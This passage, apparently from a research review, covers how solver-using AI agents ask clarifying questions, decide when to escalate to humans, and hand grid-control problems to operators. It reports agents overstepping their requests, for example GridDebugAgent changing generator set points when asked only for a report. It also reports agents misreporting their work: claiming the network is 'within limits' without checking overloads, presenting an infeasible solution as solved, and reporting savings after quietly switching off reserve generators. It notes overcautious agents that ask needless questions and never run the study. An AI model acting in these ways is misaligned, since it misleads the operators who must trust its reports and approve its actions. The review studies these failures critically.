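|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | Plain instructions | 47.2% | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| Open questions | School-scheduling agent | 48.9% | 0.64 | 3.8 |
| Open questions | Stopping reviewer | 49.4% | 0.42 | 5.6 |
| Open questions | InterOPT | 53.8% | 0.56 | 4.8 |
| Open questions | GATE | 56.0% | 0.41 | 4.8 |
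| Open questions | ORPilot interview | 58.3% | 0.27 | 4.9 |
| Multiple choice | Three answers only | 44.7% | 0.77 | 2.4 |
| Multiple choice | Three answers or a written correction | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| Multiple choice | The same, with a stopping reviewer | 51.7% | 0.61 | 2.9 |
| Multiple choice | InterOPT | 67.5% | 0.37 | 10.0 |

InterOPT's 67.5% in the multiple-choice setting is the highest score, but it asked ten questions per request. With open questions, it asked fewer than five, and 40.6% of its runs stopped too early. Much of its multiple-choice lead may therefore come from continuing to ask. ORPilot's interview found nearly as much with half as many questions. Claude Opus 4.8 matched ORPilot's 58.3% with plain instructions and 3.5 questions, so a better model also helps.

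Multiple-choice questions are easier for the user, but the right answer may not be among the choices. In 12% of the exchanges that Ge and colleagues checked, none of the three answers fitted and the user wrote a correction. If the user can't write a correction, they have to choose the nearest answer, and the agent records something false as a confirmed fact.

### Gaps that appear once work has begun

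An interview at the start can only cover gaps that are visible then. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, studied gaps that agents mostly discover while working. They introduced 1,131 gaps into 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks, three to five per task. Of the gaps, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. One database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor racing without saying how short a quick stop is.

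The agent can call a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. The tool returns the missing information if a question targets one of the gaps, and "irrelevant question" otherwise. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so the benchmark also penalises unnecessary questions. *Recall* (R) is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and *precision* (P) is the share of its questions that target a gap. *Ask-F1* combines them:

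Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a task has five gaps and the agent finds four of them with 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. The ordinary average of precision and recall would be 44%.

The table shows the results for the database tasks. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts is correct.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
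|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |

A recall of 61% is too low because the agent needs every missing fact. If a task has four gaps and the agent has a 61% chance of finding each, it finds all four in about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it has about a 36% chance of finding all four at least once, which is close to the 39.3% of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 passed.

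On the software tasks, the same four models passed 67% to 85% with full information but only 1% to 9% when they had to ask for it. Newer models did better when they had to ask, with GPT-5.5 passing 32% of the software tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 passing 15%. On the database tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 27% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 39%, so neither improved on Claude Opus 4.6.

The drops are large partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never passed without asking. The scores therefore measure agents' ability to ask, not how often ordinary requests have missing requirements.

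The failed attempts differed by model family:

- The GPT models rarely noticed a gap. They asked fewer than two questions per task and acted confidently on wrong beliefs.
- Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. This happened in 8 of the 20 database failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, even though it could have asked.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad, and often failed to recognise that its own answer was wrong.

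Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task it earned up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. On 30 new tasks of each type, its recall, precision and pass rate all improved. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, though less. The same automatic colleague answered questions in training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to phrase questions in a way that this colleague accepts.

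### Which questions are worth asking

Some missing facts don't affect the decision. In their November 2026 benchmark, *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues describe a dispatcher who runs two vehicles for door-to-door rides. Today both have to be back earlier than the agent's records show, vehicle 1 by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. Only vehicle 1's deadline changes the best plan.

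The benchmark has 43 such planning tasks, and a solver calculates how much each hidden fact matters. A plan's *loss* is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, or 1 if nobody could carry it out. The value of knowing a fact is then

Δ = min over all plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

Δ is the loss the agent risks, even with the safest plan, if it doesn't ask. It is zero if the same plan is best whatever the human answers. For example, the agent's estimate of a sweet maker's best possible profit falls from $3,250 to $2,800 when it learns the true price of glucose syrup, but the best blend stays the same. Asking about that price would make the forecast more accurate without improving the decision. The price of maltose does change the best blend, so it is worth asking about.

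Many of the facts that matter have a "twin", a similar fact about another object, but one that doesn't affect the best plan. An agent that understands its problem should learn more of the facts that matter than of the twins. The agent submits a plan and can revise it up to twice if the simulated dispatcher rejects it.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan impossible to carry out | Final plan impossible to carry out | Facts that matter, learned before first plan | Twins, learned before first plan |
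|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% | 3% | 0% |

When the agents received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, so the missing information caused most of the failures. Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions on average but learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

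An agent with a solver could estimate the value of a question by solving the problem under each possible answer. Tang and colleagues suggest this but have not tested it. The method would be easy to apply to the steel bar. A load at the tip and a spread load give very different deflections, so it is clearly worth asking where the load goes. But the agent would have to think of both possibilities before it could compare them.

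These benchmarks may also make asking harder than it is in practice. Tang and colleagues' simulated dispatcher doesn't answer general questions such as "Any other constraints?", and the other two benchmarks give no credit for them. These rules stop an agent from collecting all the facts at once, but a real dispatcher might well answer such a question by saying that vehicle 1 has to be back by ten.

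### Asking first or showing a draft

An agent could also propose a solution early and let the user correct it. Drossman and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of a real problem in San Francisco, where ten schools each need one of three start times. They used GPT-4.1 to simulate 436 parents, principals and officials with different preferences. The agent, also based on GPT-4.1, began by showing a default schedule and revised it in response to comments.

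In conversations that averaged 6.5 turns, the agent found a schedule that fully satisfied the simulated person 65.1% of the time. With one message and one reply, it succeeded 16.7% of the time, or 26.3% if the person was told to share everything in that message. Drossman and colleagues conclude that people discover preferences when they see proposals. For example, a parent may ask for a later start and object to crowded buses only after seeing a schedule that causes them.

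That is plausible for real parents, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The simulated people had all their preferences written in their instructions, so they had nothing to discover. They could also use a tool to check whether a proposed schedule was the best possible, so much of the improvement may come from having several attempts with reliable feedback.

Showing drafts helps only if the user can recognise a mistake. In one conversation, an agent that wrote its own optimisation code offered to leave some schools without a start time. The simulated principal didn't object, and the agent removed the rule requiring a start time for one of the schools. Another version of the agent couldn't make this error because it could change the model only through four predefined operations. That version succeeded 65.1% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the one that wrote code.

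The main argument for asking first is that late answers lose their value. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) withheld one fact from office and coding tasks and supplied it at different points in the work. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on a set of tasks that took 6 to 20 steps.

| When the agent received the fact | Missing goal | Missing input |
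|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

In such short tasks, 10% of the work is only the first step or two, so the agent needs to know the goal almost before it begins. Gulati and colleagues conclude that a missing input, such as which data source to use, is still worth supplying until about halfway through the task. But when the answer came 30% of the way through, the success rate was only three percentage points higher than with no answer, and the samples were small. When agents could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude asked halfway through.

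An agent should first read the available files, because many gaps only become visible there. Before starting work, it should then ask about anything the user already knows that defines the problem, such as the goal, the position of a load or a strict deadline. Showing the user draft solutions works better for trade-offs that people find hard to describe in advance, provided that a new solution takes seconds to produce.

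If a simulation takes a day, the agent can show the human the setup instead of a result. A picture of the steel bar with its supports and loads would show that the agent had spread the load, which the human could not tell from the deflection alone. ORPilot's closing summary serves the same purpose in words.

### Simulated and real users

Nearly all these results come from simulated users, who may answer more neatly than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people and 31 language models as customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Simulated customers often gave their full name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might say only that they needed help with a return.

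*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from four countries, found that simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Subtracting a fixed amount from a benchmark score therefore can't correct the error.

Tang and colleagues compared people with an ordinary simulated dispatcher on 22 of their planning tasks. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% of the simulated dispatcher's replies. Yet the agent's first plan was impossible to carry out more often with the simulated dispatcher (48.5%) than with people (32.9%). After revisions, the figures were similar, at 6.1% and 7.6%. The team then built a second simulated dispatcher that copies how people reply, including how often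 they withhold the correction, and used it for the four-model comparison.

The simulated users in OR-Clarify and HiL-Bench have a different bias. They give information only when asked, which makes them harder to work with than most people. But an agent can ask them ten questions per request without penalty, whereas a busy client might stop replying after four.

In all three benchmarks, someone knows each missing fact. Even Tang and colleagues' human participants had notes containing the facts. But an engineer may not know, for example, where a customer will hang a load. Asking the engineer won't resolve this, so the agent has to make an explicit assumption or stop.

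## Deciding when the agent is too unsure to act

When nobody can supply a missing fact, or when two runs of a simulation give different results, an agent must either act on its best answer or hand the decision to a person. How sure the agent needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple rule for this choice and test how closely language models follow it.

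### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that the agent's answer is right, H the cost of the human's time and W the cost of a wrong answer. Escalating always costs H. Acting costs nothing if the answer is right and W if it is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W. Escalating is cheaper when H < (1 − p) × W, or

p < 1 − H/W

Suppose checking a simulation takes $500 of an engineer's time, and a wrong result would cost $20,000 in scrapped parts. The agent should then act without a check only if its chance of being right is above 1 − 500/20,000, or 97.5%. If its chance is 90%, it should ask the engineer, because acting would cost $2,000 on average and the check costs $500.

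The agent has to estimate p. If it is overconfident by five percentage points, it treats a 95% chance of being right as certainty and acts, at an expected cost of $1,000, when asking would have cost $500. It acts whenever p is at least 92.5%, and at 92.5% acting costs $1,500 on average. An agent that is underconfident by five points never acts, because it would rate even a certain answer at 95%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more.

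Their rule assumes that the human is always right. This holds in their experiments, where the correct answer is whatever people actually decided, but engineers make mistakes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju don't cover this case, but the rule is easy to extend. If the engineer leaves an error in 1% of cases, escalating costs $500 plus 1% of $20,000, or $700. The threshold falls to 96.5%, and in general it becomes

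p < q − H/W

where q is the chance that the human gets it right. The relevant q is the human's success rate on the cases that the agent escalates, which may be harder than average. If the engineer missed errors in 10% of those, the threshold would be 87.5%.

Machine-learning researchers studied similar decisions long before language-model agents existed. In *selective prediction*, a model answers only the cases it is most confident about, which makes its answers more accurate. *Learning to defer* trains a model together with a rule for passing cases to an expert, so the rule can reflect where the expert does better. These methods usually rely on a classifier's internal probabilities, which many commercial language models don't reveal.

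### When eight models ask for help

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on four kinds of recorded decision: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each prompt described one case and added a statistical hint, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The prompts didn't mention costs.

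Some hints were more reliable than others, so the researchers could plot how often a model escalated against how accurate its predictions were. They fitted a straight line to the points to find the model's *implicit threshold*, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column applies the cost rule in reverse to give the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of a human's time at which that threshold would be right.

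| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means the model would escalate more than half its cases even if it were always right. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since the larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalates much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. The figures are rough because some models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily with accuracy, so a straight line fits them poorly.

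The models were not given any costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that used GPT-5-mini for the $20,000 decision without stating the cost could expect it to act on most answers that had a 60% chance of being right, at an average cost of $8,000 per action.

The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from the point on its curve that matched its new escalation rate. This implied accuracy was higher than the real one in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its real 78%, but for particular types of case it was up to 38 points too low or 27 points too high. A good average calibration score therefore doesn't show that an agent can tell which types of case it handles badly.

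### Stating the cost, reasoning and fine-tuning

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer carries four times the penalty of escalating, so a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They also gave the models more room to reason before answering. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower penalty.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
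|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen gained almost nothing when only the cost was stated or only more reasoning was allowed. More reasoning alone improved its predictions, but Qwen also escalated less, so it acted on too many doubtful ones. It needed both the stated cost and enough reasoning to work out what that cost implied. GPT-5-mini always does some reasoning, which may be why stating the cost helped it even at the lowest reasoning setting.

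Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalating if the result was above 1. The trained model made the right choice almost every time on all four kinds of decision, including film ratings, which were not in its training data.

However, the prompt gave the model its accuracy, so it only had to do the arithmetic. Without this figure, the model guessed its accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and the share of right choices fell to about 84%. Even this share overstates the model's judgement, because any guess from 75% to 85% leads to the same decision at most of the cost ratios tested. At a ratio of four, where the guess affects the decision, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. At the engineering example's ratio of 40, a model that always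 guessed 75% to 85% would escalate everything.

### Escalating partway through a task

An agent may notice that a simulation is going badly long before it has an answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats the choice of when to hand over as an *optimal-stopping problem*, in which evidence arrives step by step and the agent must weigh the benefit of more evidence against the drawbacks of waiting for it. The paper's agent hands over to a stronger language model, but the same reasoning applies to handing over to a human.

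After each step, the agent updates its estimate of the chance that its finished answer will be right. At the last step, the agent has nothing more to learn, so the choice is the same as in the extended cost rule. Shaikh's formula for that step gives the same 96.5% for the engineering example.

Before the last step, two considerations pull in opposite directions. Handing over now saves the cost of the remaining work. If finishing the simulation would take another $400 of computing, the threshold rises by 400/20,000, or two percentage points, to 98.5%. On the other hand, the next step may settle the doubt. Suppose the agent has a finished result with a 90% chance of being right, and escalating costs $700 including the engineer's own errors. For $50 it can first run a check that catches 80% of errors and never raises a false alarm. If the result passes, the chance that it is right rises to 97.8%,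 and the agent can act. The average cost is

$50 + 8% × $700 + 2% × $20,000 = $506

which is less than the $700 for asking at once. If the check caught only half of the errors, a pass would raise the chance to just 94.7%. The agent would have to escalate whatever the outcome, so the $50 would be wasted.

The best policy for a longer task comes from working backwards. At each step, the lowest expected cost from that point on is the smaller of two amounts:

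- the cost of escalating now
- the cost of one more step, plus the lowest expected cost after it

Shaikh proves that the best policy has a threshold at every step, provided that each new piece of evidence is independent of the others given the final outcome. The threshold can rise or fall as the task goes on. Shaikh also proves that, for an agent that considers only handing over now or finishing the task, bad estimates add an average cost of at most the cost of a mistake times the average error in the estimates. With a $20,000 mistake and estimates that are off by five percentage points, this limit is $1,000, which is what the overconfident agent loses when the true chance is 92.5%. Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a more elaborate rule.

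In Shaikh's simulation, which used artificial data, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% as the share of failures that looked like successes rose from 0% to 30%. The agent also escalated fewer cases, down from 47% to 37%, because it couldn't detect these failures. Errors that engineering software doesn't report could have the same effect.

The one test on real models was much narrower. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B attempted 257 short programming tasks and could hand over to the 7B version. A statistical model estimated the small model's chance of success from its uncertainty about each token so far. Handing over as soon as the estimate fell below a fixed threshold solved about 75% of the tasks, compared with 62.3% for the small model alone. It used 30% fewer tokens than a method that let the small model finish every task first. The saving in money is less clear because the count treats tokens from both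 models as equally expensive.

In this experiment, the larger model failed 19% of all tasks but 44% of those the smaller model had failed, which shows that an expert can do worse on escalated cases than on cases overall. The threshold was fixed, so the experiment did not test the optimal-stopping policy.

### The agent's own confidence

The rule needs a probability, which the agent could be asked to state, but *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) cites evidence that agents' stated confidence is far too high. *COOPA* (2026) describes an optimisation agent that scores its own parameters, variables, objective and constraints from 0 to 100 and uses the scores to choose between several formulations. That choice requires only that better formulations tend to score higher. Using the scores to decide when to escalate would also require them to match how often the agent is right, so that, for example,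 about 97% of answers scored 97 are correct.

Training can improve calibration. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict at each step whether it would eventually complete its task. In a text-based household game, the average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to under 12. The remaining gap is still far too large for a threshold of 97.5%.

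Another option is to train a separate model to predict when the agent is wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this for content moderation and sets the threshold from the cost of mistakes and the hourly pay of human reviewers. Training such a model takes many cases with known answers. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that these are expensive to collect for agents, because each one requires a complete run and a human verdict. They would be even more expensive for simulations that take hours.

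### Runs that agree

Running an agent several times and comparing the answers requires no training. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested this on questions that require combining facts from several articles. Each model answered only if all three of its runs agreed. Under this rule, three of the four models answered 54% to 62% of the questions and were right on 87% to 88% of those, which is 6 to 14 percentage points more accurate than a single run. By the cost rule, such an answer is safe to act on if a mistake costs no more than about eight times as much as a human's time, so agreement between runs wouldn't be enough for the $20,000 decision.

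Runs can also agree because they all make the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 and smaller versions of it. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time, and still wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of its answers agreed. An exploratory comparison found that GPT and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so a second model isn't a fully independent check. These are older models, but GPT-4.1 also repeated a mistake when using tools in the welding study, where it named the same wrong weld in all three runs.

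The evidence from optimisation is indirect. Li and Hai had Qwen2.5-7B write several optimisation models for each NL4OPT word problem. The most common optimum was right for 39.3% of the problems, although at least one of the models was right for 50.6%. Even when the shared optimum is right, the formulations that produced it may be wrong, as Li and colleagues stress in their work on OptArgus.

Even a score that separates right from wrong answers almost perfectly may not improve the results. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, tested an agent that reworded its prompt three times and replaced its answer if fewer than half of the new answers matched. With a small model, right answers nearly always scored higher than wrong ones. Yet every task ended the same way as with a single answer, even though the agent made more than four times as many model calls. Detecting a wrong answer doesn't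 help if the agent replaces it with another wrong one. Handing the problem to a human works better in such cases, provided that the human can solve it.

Sethi also shows that some experiments can't detect an improvement because the agent makes too few errors. A method that only replaces wrong answers can't correct more cases than the agent got wrong. In one of Sethi's tests, the agent made four errors, but statistical significance required at least six changed results. The OpenFOAM experiment on self-criticism had the same problem.

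### Results that pass or fail a check

A failed check can trigger escalation without an estimated probability of error, as it does in the carbon dioxide system. But to apply the cost rule to results that pass, the agent needs an estimate of how often they are right, meaning that the optimum matches the published answer. This rate can be calculated from Li and Hai's counts for 5,769 optimisation models that Qwen2.5-7B wrote for four benchmarks.

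| Check | Models flagged | Right among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34% |
| Falsification tests | 1,094 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | about 4,370 | about 90% |

Passing the falsification tests, which can only prove faults, hardly changes the odds that the agent's result is correct. The judge's approval changes them much more. That approval would justify acting if a mistake cost less than about ten times as much as a review, but not in the engineering example, where a mistake costs 40 times as much.

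Li and Hai calculate that reviewing the models flagged by their tests is worthwhile once a missed error costs more than 1.41 times as much as a review, because the tests flag 1.41 models for every wrong one they find. But this calculation only compares reviewing the flagged models with reviewing none. If a missed error costs 40 times as much as a review, reviewing every model would be far cheaper than reviewing only the flagged ones, because 65% of the unflagged models are also wrong.

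The judge was also a much stronger model than the one it judged. Its approval would probably be less reliable if it had written the formulation itself, because it could miss the same things when checking as it did when writing. *VERAS* (2026) also warns about such shared omissions.

### Repair attempts and unfamiliar problems

The number of failed attempts is easy to record and helps somewhat in predicting whether the agent will succeed. In Shi and Zhang's OpenFOAM experiment, 87% of the cases still unsolved after two calls to the software were solved within ten. The figure was 84% after three calls and 64% after five, though the 64% is based on only 11 cases. An agent that asked for help after three calls would have handed over 25 cases, 21 of which it could have solved by itself.

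Code-repair tools usually stop after three or five attempts, and *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) notes that developers often choose such limits without evidence. The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests comparing effort with progress instead. An agent that has used 80% of its budget but finished only 30% of the task is unlikely to succeed with what remains. Neither a fixed limit nor this comparison can detect a silent error.

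The handbook also recommends lower confidence when a problem is far from any the agent remembers, but gives no measurements. The nearest evidence is from OpenFOAM tests by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, in which MiniMax-M2.1 went wrong on tasks far from any tutorial but GPT-5.2 did not. The distance at which an agent should ask for help therefore depends on the model, so a limit set for one model may be wrong for its successor.

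MarkovSim, the Abaqus system, comes closest to using such signals for escalation. According to Lei and colleagues, its agent asks the engineer when it is uncertain, when a decision has serious consequences, or when a step has failed a fixed number of times. About four in five reviews ended without a correction. By the cost rule, the reviews were worthwhile if an uncorrected mistake would have cost more than five times as much as a review. But some reviews were compulsory, so the results don't show whether the agent asked at the right times.

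None of these studies measures how well an agent running an engineering solver chooses which cases to escalate to a person. To measure this, a study would have to record the agent's confidence signals in every run and independently check every result, including those the agent accepted. It would also need about 120 accepted results, all correct, to show with 95% confidence that accepted results are right at least 97.5% of the time. FoamBench has only 110 cases.

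## Handing a problem over to a human operator: power grid control

An agent that escalates a problem must hand it over in a form that someone else can use. Power grids are a good setting for studying this because grid operators rely on solvers, work under time pressure and hand over to one another at every shift change.

### What a grid operator decides

An operator keeps generation equal to demand and keeps equipment within its limits. Voltage should stay close to its nominal value at every *bus*, a point where lines, generators or customers connect, and no line should carry more than its thermal rating. The grid should also survive the sudden loss of any single line, transformer or generator, a rule called N-1. To do this, the operator can change a generator's output or voltage set point, switch lines, adjust transformers or, as a last resort, cut off customers.

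Agents call three kinds of solver for this work:

- *Power flow* computes the voltages and line flows that result from a given pattern of generation and demand.
- *Optimal power flow* finds the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand within the limits.
- *Outage analysis* removes one piece of equipment at a time and solves the grid again.

A power flow has to satisfy this equation at every bus i:

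Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ [Gᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)]

Here Pᵢ is the net power that enters the grid at the bus, V and θ are the size and phase angle of each voltage, and G and B describe the lines. Language models can't solve such equations reliably by themselves. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.5 misjudged the line flows in a 118-bus network by an average of 99 MW. When the model could call a power flow solver, the error was 0.0025 MW.

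### A repair that went beyond the request

Rojas and colleagues also built GridDebugAgent, which uses GPT-4o to diagnose and repair problems in a simulated grid. In their published example, the user asks it to disconnect line 2-3 and report any voltage violations or overloads. The agent works in four steps:

1. It saves a copy of the network, disconnects the line in the model and runs a power flow.
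2. It compares the voltages with the allowed range of 0.95 to 1.05 times nominal. Buses 5 and 7 are too high, at 1.070 and 1.090.
3. It lowers the voltage set points of two generators to 1.05.
4. It runs the power flow again, finds no voltage violations and reports that it has repaired the network.

The user had asked only for a report and had not asked the agent to repair anything. The agent also never checked for overloads, although the request mentioned them, so its closing statement that the network is "within limits" applies only to the voltages.

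The agent's explanation is doubtful too. It attributes the high voltages to the disconnected line, but it never ran the one extra power flow, with the line in place, that would have settled the question. In another of Rojas and colleagues' examples, a 14-bus test network with no line removed has exactly the same voltages at buses 5 and 7 as the network in the repair example. They don't name the repair example's network, but if it is the same one, the voltages were already too high before the outage.

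GridDebugAgent removed every violation in 17 of 39 test cases on networks of 14, 30 and 57 buses, leaving 22 that a human would have to take over. It succeeded in 8 of 13 cases on the smallest network but only 3 of 13 on the largest, where it often ran out of steps. GPT-4o without the solver repaired 3 of the 39, but it was allowed only one action per case, so the comparison doesn't show how much the solver helped and how much the further attempts did.

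### What the second power flow leaves open

The second power flow shows that the model has a steady state with acceptable voltages. It doesn't show that the grid would reach that state safely, because a power flow leaves out the seconds after a line trips, when generators can fall out of step with one another. It also doesn't show whether the grid could survive another outage. Checking that would require a new outage analysis with line 2-3 already disconnected.

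The model may also differ from the real grid. Demand changes from minute to minute, and a line that the model shows as connected may be out of service. This happened on 14 August 2003, before a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. According to the final report of the two governments' task force, the Midwest coordinator's program for estimating the state of the grid gave no usable solution for much of that afternoon, partly because its model lacked up-to-date information about line outages. An analyst corrected the status of one line but then forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on.

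An operator who receives the agent's repair therefore needs to know when the data was recorded and should compare the model's starting voltages with current measurements before changing any set point.

### GridMind and Grid-Mind

Two unrelated systems have almost the same name. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a system from Argonne National Laboratory for optimal power flow and outage analysis. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes one for studying whether a grid can accept a new generator or a large new customer. Both work only on simulated grids.

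| | GridMind | Grid-Mind |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does alone | Changes loads in the model, solves it and ranks outages | Runs studies and recommends approval or rejection |
| What goes to a human | No approval step described | Missing inputs, failed solves and untraceable numbers |
| Models tested | Six, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet | Mainly DeepSeek-V3 |
| Main result | All solved the 118-bus optimal power flow | Right choice of tool for 42 of 50 requests |

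GridMind's perfect score should be treated with some caution. Jin and colleagues print a log in which the solver reports success on the 118-bus network although generation falls 374 MW short of the 4,242 MW demand. A real grid can't run with a gap of almost 9%, and the system is supposed to accept a solution only if the mismatch is tiny. The agent warned the user about the gap but still presented the case as solved and went on to analyse outages. It found no overloaded lines after any of 186 outages, whereas the paper's main results for the same network include an overload of 137%. If a check only adds a warning, the user has to notice that the result is unusable.

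Grid-Mind decides whether to approve a connection by checking fixed limits on voltage, line loading and similar quantities, so the language model can't approve one because it sounds reasonable. Shamseldein added further safeguards after DeepSeek-R1 said, without calling the solver, that a bus could take about 127 MW of new load. The solver gave a limit of 3.9 MW. A program now recognises questions about capacity and sends them straight to the solver. In a later test on eight such questions, both DeepSeek models called the solver even without this program, so the test couldn't show whether the safeguard helps.

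Another rule requires the agent to ask when a request lacks the bus, the size or the type of connection. With this rule, it handled all 15 incomplete requests correctly, up from 2. But it handled only 11 of the 16 complete requests correctly, mostly because it asked for details it didn't need. In a small trial, GPT-4o kept asking for confirmation on all its eight complete requests and never ran a study.

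These scores measure whether the agent chose the right tool. Shamseldein has not yet compared the studies' results with reference results from a utility's software. He says unclear cases are meant to go to a human for review, but does not report testing this.

### Outages that the agents never tried

A human can review only the problems that the agent reports. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, Konjicija and Peleš (2026) asked four models to find the most critical line outages in a synthetic 200-bus grid. All four found the outage that raised costs most, by 21.6%. But two other outages were worse, because they left no way to run the grid within its limits. GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro found one of these and missed the other, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed both.

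The agents chose which outages to test and stopped before they reached the dangerous ones. The grid has only 246 lines and transformers, so an ordinary program could have tested the loss of each one and left the agent to explain the results. When an agent hands over to an operator, it should at least state how many outages it tested, because if it tested only a few, it may have missed a more critical line than the one it reports.

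In another task, the agents had to lower the cost of generation by adjusting generator outputs. The outputs were already the cheapest possible, and two models correctly reported no improvement. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead switched off generators that had been running as a reserve, and reported savings of 36.9% and 34.9%. An operator who saw only the savings might approve the plan without realising that the agent had changed the problem.

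Konjicija and Peleš let an operator pause the search between steps, add an instruction or replace the goal. An operator could have used these controls to correct the two models early, but only if they were watching closely enough to notice the change.

### Which actions need approval

Rojas and colleagues distinguish *read tools*, which fetch or compute information, from *write tools*, which change something outside the agent. They recommend safeguards on write tools, such as a simulation, a rule check or a human's confirmation.

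The same command can need human approval in one setting and not in another. In GridDebugAgent, the command that disconnects a line changes only a model, and the agent can restore its saved copy. If a developer connected that command to real switches, the agent's first step would disconnect a real line. The harness should therefore require approval based on what the tool is connected to, instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction.

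For a grid agent, a sensible division would be:

- The agent may read measurements, copy the model and run any simulation without asking.
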